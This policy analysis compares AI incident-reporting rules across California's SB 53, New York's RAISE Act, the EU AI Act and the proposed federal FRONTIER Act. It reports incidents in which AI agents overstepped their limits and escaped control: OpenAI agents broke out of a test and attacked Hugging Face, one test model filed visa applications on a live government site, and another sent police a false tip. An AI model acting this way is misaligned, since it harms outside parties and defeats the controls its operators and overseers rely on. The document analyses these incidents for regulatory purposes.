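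The reason is that three of the four triggers require physical injury or catastrophic damage, and the attack was on computer systems. That leaves the deception trigger, which Arnold and Llerena were unsure about. Escaping a test environment may subvert a developer's controls, but the trigger also requires the model to have used deceptive techniques against the developer in a way that demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

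The July 2025 text might well have covered the incident, because it made loss of control that damaged property reportable, and the committee's amendments defined property to include intangible property. CalChamber objected that SB 1047 used a vague phrase about a sustained sequence of unsafe behaviour that no user had requested. That phrase also describes the incident rather well. According to Pho, Wiener thinks Newsom should have accepted the earlier bill.

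In this case, the lack of a reporting duty may have made little difference to the public. OpenAI acknowledged its role within days of Hugging Face's disclosure, so a report filed near SB 53's 15-day limit could have arrived after the news. The duty would matter more if the victim kept quiet or never noticed.

The Attorney General alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. A wider duty that covered smaller escapes could also have alerted the state earlier if OpenAI ignored the signs, but not if it missed them, because a company can't report what it has not discovered.

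OpenAI disclosed the incident to the EU's AI Office. It is less clear whether the AI Act required this, because the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, and the Commission relies on a code of practice and separate guidelines to apply the term to general-purpose models. But the EU definition includes serious harm to property without a billion-dollar threshold, so a company has more reason to report when in doubt.

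One incident cannot show how many trivial reports a broader trigger would produce. But in late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, so regulators seem to have had too little information, at least about frontier models, rather than too much.

### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it in August 2026. OpenAI wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

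More safeguards do not necessarily mean more incident reports. California would have to change the reporting triggers to clearly cover an event like the Hugging Face attack. The simplest amendment would make loss of control reportable when it damages property or gives a model unauthorised access to someone else's systems. Deleting the injury requirement would go further and could cover minor escapes within a company's own network, which would make BSA's concern about noise relevant.

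The suspicion that a market leader asks for stricter rules to burden smaller rivals is fairly weak in the case of incident reporting. A start-up that builds on someone else's model has no duty to report under SB 53, and smaller frontier developers do not face its civil penalties. A broader trigger would add some monitoring and legal work for those smaller developers, but most of the extra filing would fall on companies that had incidents. The criticism would be stronger for requirements with high fixed costs, such as annual audits.

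In 2025, the trade groups CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet had made nearly the opposite complaint, arguing that SB 53 focused too much on large developers because small companies could also build dangerous models. They gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.

### Reports as evidence

A company that reports an incident states in writing that its product was involved in something dangerous, often before the company understands what happened. It has reason to fear that a prosecutor or an injured customer will later quote the report in court.

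SB 53 partly addresses concerns about disclosure. Incident reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and competitors cannot use that law to obtain them. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish information about incidents only in anonymised and aggregated form. Before passing a report on, officials must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

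However, an exemption from public-records requests does not by itself stop a court from ordering a company to produce a report, or the state from relying on one. Moving the reports from the Attorney General to the Office of Emergency Services means the prosecutor no longer receives them directly, but the Office may share them with other state bodies.

SB 53 requires a developer to explain why an incident qualifies for reporting, though not to admit fault. Under the deception trigger, the developer must state that a model's behaviour showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and a plaintiff would want to quote that statement. The law gives some protection to a developer whose early account is wrong, because its ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts those made reasonably and in good faith.

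Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to protect confidential information, but the Commission's draft guidance does not address whether a report amounts to an admission of fault. AFME did not raise the question either, and was evidently more worried about duplicate reports than about incriminating ones. It asked for a secure way to submit evidence, but it also wanted the reporting template to include more details that a rejected loan applicant's lawyer would want to know, such as the legal basis for processing personal data and whether the system made automated decisions.

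The case against OpenAI shows that the fear has some basis. The Attorney General's complaint cites OpenAI's own account that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, as evidence of "alarming gaps" in the company's monitoring. The suit relies on unfair-competition and public-nuisance law and also accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

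Staying silent would not have protected OpenAI, though. The Attorney General had already subpoenaed the company, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The lawsuit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations, according to Johnson's (2026) *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. Legislators could reduce the risk by barring courts from treating an incident report as an admission of fault, while still letting plaintiffs prove the underlying facts by other means. Companies would then have less reason to delay reports while their lawyers rewrote them.

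## Overlapping rules across states and countries

When several authorities each require a report, companies worry more that what they file could later serve as evidence. They complain that one event can fall under several laws in the EU, and that in the US, states write their own rules while Congress and the White House prepare others.

### Several EU laws, one event

AFME, the banks' association, asked the European Commission for a "report once" rule. It pointed to three EU laws that already require reports:

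- the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), under which financial firms report major IT incidents
- the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under which organisations report breaches of personal data, normally within 72 hours
- the Cyber Resilience Act, under which makers of digital products report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting

Article 73(9) of the AI Act already removes some duplicate reporting, because a provider with equivalent duties under another EU law has to report only infringements of fundamental-rights obligations. For example, if a scoring system that a bank built for itself malfunctions and causes serious property damage, the bank doesn't have to report it under the AI Act if DORA counts as equivalent. The bank would still have to report discrimination by the system.

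The Commission asked in its consultation which laws are equivalent, and AFME answered "Always" for all three laws. AFME could not identify an incident that those laws don't cover, apart from infringements of fundamental rights, and it considered reports of such infringements to be duplicates of GDPR reports. It therefore wanted the exemption to cover these infringements too.

This doesn't work for the bank in the loan example. A personal data breach under the GDPR is a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or exposure of data. A scoring system that gives weight to postcodes may be running exactly as built, with every record intact. The discriminatory refusals probably aren't a major IT incident under DORA either. If lawmakers granted AFME's request in full, the bank might not have to tell any authority about them. AFME also mentioned overlap with employment and anti-discrimination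 law, but banning discrimination doesn't by itself require the bank to report it.

AFME makes a stronger case with its example of a broken data feed, which could be an IT incident, a data breach and an AI incident at once. Its better proposal for such cases was that any future EU reporting hub should also accept AI Act reports, with financial authorities passing on the DORA reports. This would reduce filings without removing a reporting duty.

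The Commission proposed such a hub twelve days later, on 19 November 2025, in a bill broader than the Digital Omnibus on AI. The EU's cybersecurity agency would run a single entry point for reports under five laws, including DORA and the GDPR. The AI Act was not one of them, so a bank would still file its AI Act report separately.

### OpenAI's letter to Governor Newsom

OpenAI wanted California to accept other governments' arrangements in place of its own. In a letter to Newsom dated 11 August, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked the state to treat frontier developers as compliant with its requirements if they signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, or entered into a "safety-oriented agreement" with a federal agency. The Code is a voluntary document that companies can follow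 to show they meet the AI Act's duties for models. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the Code, and it had agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, evaluate its models' national-security capabilities.

Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, did not mention incident reports or name SB 53. But the bill had included a reporting duty since July, and a developer that California deemed compliant with its "state requirements" would presumably not have had to report.

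The two routes would have had very different effects on incident reporting. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter commit to reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Their first report is due within two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A developer on this route would have reported incidents to the AI Office, though not to California. The CAISI agreement, as Lehane described it, was about evaluating models, so a developer that chose only that route could have satisfied California without committing to report incidents to anyone.

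Lehane mainly argued that national bodies can run tests that "a state simply cannot do", because the tests need sensitive information and national-security expertise. This is a good reason for California not to run its own bioweapons evaluations, but it has little to do with incident reports, since a state office doesn't need classified information to receive a short description of what went wrong.

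In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the blogger nomadsvagabonds made a similar reply and accused OpenAI of confusing harmonisation with substitution. Harmonisation aligns definitions and cuts duplicate paperwork, while each government keeps its power to enforce. Under substitution, compliance with one framework counts as compliance with another, and the second government loses that power. The blogger also objected that the Code is voluntary, but that matters less for incident reporting, because Article 55 of the AI Act binds the developer whether or not it signs. The bigger difficulty is that California can't enforce EU law and has no right to see reports made under it. OpenAI's proposal also depended on signing the Code, not on following it.

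In a summary published the next day, OpenAI (2025) placed more emphasis on the number of state bills, about 1,000 that year, and warned of a patchwork that "could slow innovation without improving safety".

Anthropic also preferred federal rules, but when it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it argued that AI was advancing too fast to wait for agreement in Washington. It listed the 15-day incident report among the bill's requirements. Jack Clark of Anthropic had given Congress a more self-interested reason to act early, saying that without a federal framework, an accident could bring "really really extreme over-regulation", according to a transcript by nomadsvagabonds. The two companies therefore disagreed more about what should apply until federal rules were in place than about which government should regulate.

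### The equivalence that California accepted

SB 53 as enacted includes a form of deemed compliance specifically for incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and if it aims to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and California treats it as compliant for as long as it does so. A developer that makes this declaration and then fails to meet the federal standard violates California law.

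This gives OpenAI much less than it wanted. The EU Code doesn't qualify, signing is not enough, and the state can still impose penalties. But California does make a concession, because the federal standard need not require reports to the state, so a developer could comply fully without telling the Office of Emergency Services about an incident.

### The campaign against state and city rules

Trade groups still make the patchwork argument, mostly about AI laws in general. In May 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto SB 5, a broad AI law, because it "risks creating a fragmented regulatory environment". Lamont signed it anyway, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December, CCIA (2026) again warned that companies face "varying definitions, obligations, and enforcement standards" across states. Its announcement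 covered chatbots, digital replicas, audits and liability for users' actions, but not incident reporting.

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, testified to New York City Council on ten local AI bills in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (2026). It supported efforts to promote transparency about AI incidents and asked only that deadlines leave "adequate time to verify facts and assess materiality". It objected much more strongly to other parts of the package, such as mandatory third-party validation and private lawsuits.

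The Chamber also told the council to consider whether the bills were necessary now that New York State had the RAISE Act. The question is reasonable for frontier developers, since a third layer of reports, to a city, would add little. But RAISE imposes no duties on a bank whose software discriminates, so a city rule for such businesses would not duplicate it.

The Chamber's case relies heavily on small businesses. Jordan Crenshaw of the Chamber reports that 65% of them worry about litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws. The reporting duties in SB 53 and RAISE apply only to frontier developers, so this figure is weak evidence about those laws, though it may be a fair measure of anxiety about AI laws overall.

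### What the $600 billion figure measures

The largest number in the debate comes from CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). Trevor Wagener, the group's chief economist, estimated that the federal government would gain $600 billion through 2035 if Congress overrode state laws that target AI.

The first is a $39 billion saving on government procurement. Wagener expected the government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years. He took a 15% productivity gain for workers who use AI, assumed that pre-emption would raise adoption by 20%, and multiplied the two to get a 3% saving.

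The second part, $561 billion in extra tax, is much weaker. Wagener took a Penn Wharton estimate that AI will raise US GDP by 1.5% by 2035, and counted 17.3% of the additional output as federal revenue. Penn Wharton was estimating the effect of AI, so crediting the whole gain to pre-emption assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy if state laws stayed in place. If pre-emption raised the gain by a fifth, in line with the procurement half, the extra tax would be roughly $94 billion if Penn Wharton's figure already included that increase, or $112 billion if it didn't.

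The estimate also more than doubled in six months. CCIA's earlier paper, *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), had put the benefit at up to $269 billion, made up of a $65 billion procurement saving and a $204 billion tax gain. The procurement saving was higher than in the November estimate, but the tax gain was lower because Wagener had counted a flat $120 billion of additional output each year. In November he let the annual gain grow to $659 billion. The total rose because of how he projected growth, not because of new evidence about what state laws cost.

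Neither version includes a figure for incident reporting. Wagener counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, on many subjects, but did not estimate the cost of any one of them. Even if his total were right, it would not show how much a company would save by filing one fewer incident report in California.

### Congress and the FRONTIER Act

Congress has come close to acting several times. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they followed it with a narrower bill on frontier models, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

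The bill would require a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. The triggers are broader than California's because they include any unauthorised access to model weights and any loss of control, whether or not someone is hurt. An incident like the Hugging Face attack would probably qualify.

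In exchange, Section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for incident reporting, transparency about catastrophic risk, or outside audits. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets, which suggests that the word "new" does not spare laws already in force.

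States could still require the bank to report its discriminatory refusals. The federal reporting duty would apply only to frontier developers, but the bar on state rules would protect any company that builds, trains or owns an AI model and isn't solely a deployer. Read literally, the bar would prevent a state from making the developer of a smaller model report a safety incident, even though federal law wouldn't require a report either. A court might read the clause more narrowly because its heading refers to "frontier AI".

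The bill might not ease companies' fear of prosecutors. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Dozens of prosecutors might read a developer's single filing. In California, by contrast, the report goes to an emergency-services office.

Safety and consumer groups opposed trading away state laws. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations urged the Senate to set a strong federal minimum and let states go beyond it. They also said AI companies had "not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents" involving unreleased models.

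On 19 November, Trahan moved towards their position. She published a summary of an updated bill with "floor" pre-emption, under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month, Broadband Breakfast reported. The original bill has been in committee since July, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

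The change may matter less for incident reporting than it seems. If the July triggers and deadline remain, the federal rule would be stricter than California's on both. It would match New York's 72-hour deadline but cover more incidents. Neither state's current rule would obviously be more protective than the federal one, unless reporting to the state's own officials counts as a protection. A floor would mainly leave states free to go further later, for example by requiring reports of near misses, so it would not give CCIA the single rulebook it wants.

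### The White House's demand

The executive branch has acted on incident reporting without waiting for Congress. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website, after the practice form it was supposed to use failed to load. The White House's AI task force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and act quickly to remedy any harm, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Days later it asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design the reporting process.

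Congress has not enacted a duty to back up this demand, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored it. "Immediately" is also less definite than 72 hours. In another of Anthropic's cases, a model sent a false tip to Philadelphia's police in July, and the company did not detect it until late September. A deadline that runs from the event would have expired long before the company knew about it.

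Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices for handling such incidents. They define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that it was not instructed to take and that compromise its operator's controls, even if no one outside the company is affected. The visa applications seem to fit this definition but would not meet any of California's four triggers.

SB 53 lets California designate federal guidance as well as federal law, so the state could in principle accept reports made under these practices in place of those its own rules require. The Office of Emergency Services would first have to find that the practices set a reporting standard as strict as the 15-day legal deadline, which is doubtful because they are voluntary. If it did, a developer that chose this route would break state law by ignoring the guidance, even though federal law doesn't require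 developers to follow it.

### One incident, four reports

Suppose that at 9:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, a large US frontier developer finds that its agents escaped from a test, disabled a Lyon hospital's computers and caused a patient's death. The developer has signed the EU Code and has already shut the agents down.

| Recipient | Source of the duty | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Federal officials | White House demand | Immediately |
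| New York's Department of Financial Services | RAISE Act | Thursday 4 March, 9:00 |
| EU AI Office | AI Act, Article 55, and the Code of Practice | Without undue delay, and by 6 March under the Code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 | 16 March |

If the agents were still running and more patients were in danger, both states would also require a notice to a suitable authority within 24 hours.

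The deadlines don't conflict, because a developer that meets the shortest one can meet them all. It is harder to decide whether an incident meets each law's test. In California and New York, the test is whether the developer lost control of a frontier model and someone died. In the EU, it is whether the model led to a death, directly or indirectly. This incident meets both tests. If the patient had survived unharmed, the state duties probably wouldn't apply, but the EU duty still could if the attack had seriously harmed property.

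Companies and legislators have put forward several remedies for this overlap, and they would remove different amounts of it.

| Remedy | California report | New York report | EU report | Federal report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common form | Due | Due | Due | Still demanded |
| OpenAI's 2025 proposal, if California adopted it | Not due | Due | Due | Still demanded |
| SB 53's equivalence clause, once the state designates a federal standard | Replaced by the federal report | Due | Due | Due under that standard |
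| FRONTIER Act, July text | Not due | Not due | Due | Due within 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act with a floor | Due if the state law is more protective | Due if the state law is more protective | Due | Presumably due within 72 hours |

A common reporting form is the least controversial option, since every authority still receives a report and can enforce its own law. It would be easy to draft for the US because the report contents required by California and those in the FRONTIER Act are nearly identical. But it would mostly save time filling out forms, since the developer's lawyers would still have to check each law's definition of an incident, and each recipient would still handle the report under its own confidentiality rules.

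Deemed compliance removes a reporting duty, so its value depends on what replaces that duty. Under SB 53's clause, the replacement must be a reporting standard at least as strict as California's. Under OpenAI's proposal, it could have been an agreement to test models, with no reporting. In the Lyon case, New York would still have received a report, but California could have given up its own without another reporting duty replacing it.

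Of the US remedies, pre-emption removes the most state duties and is the hardest to reverse, because a state that finds the federal rule too weak can't restore its own. California can revoke a designation under SB 53 if the federal standard becomes weaker, but under the July version of the FRONTIER Act it would need Congress to change the law. None of the US remedies would affect the report to the AI Office, which only the EU can waive.
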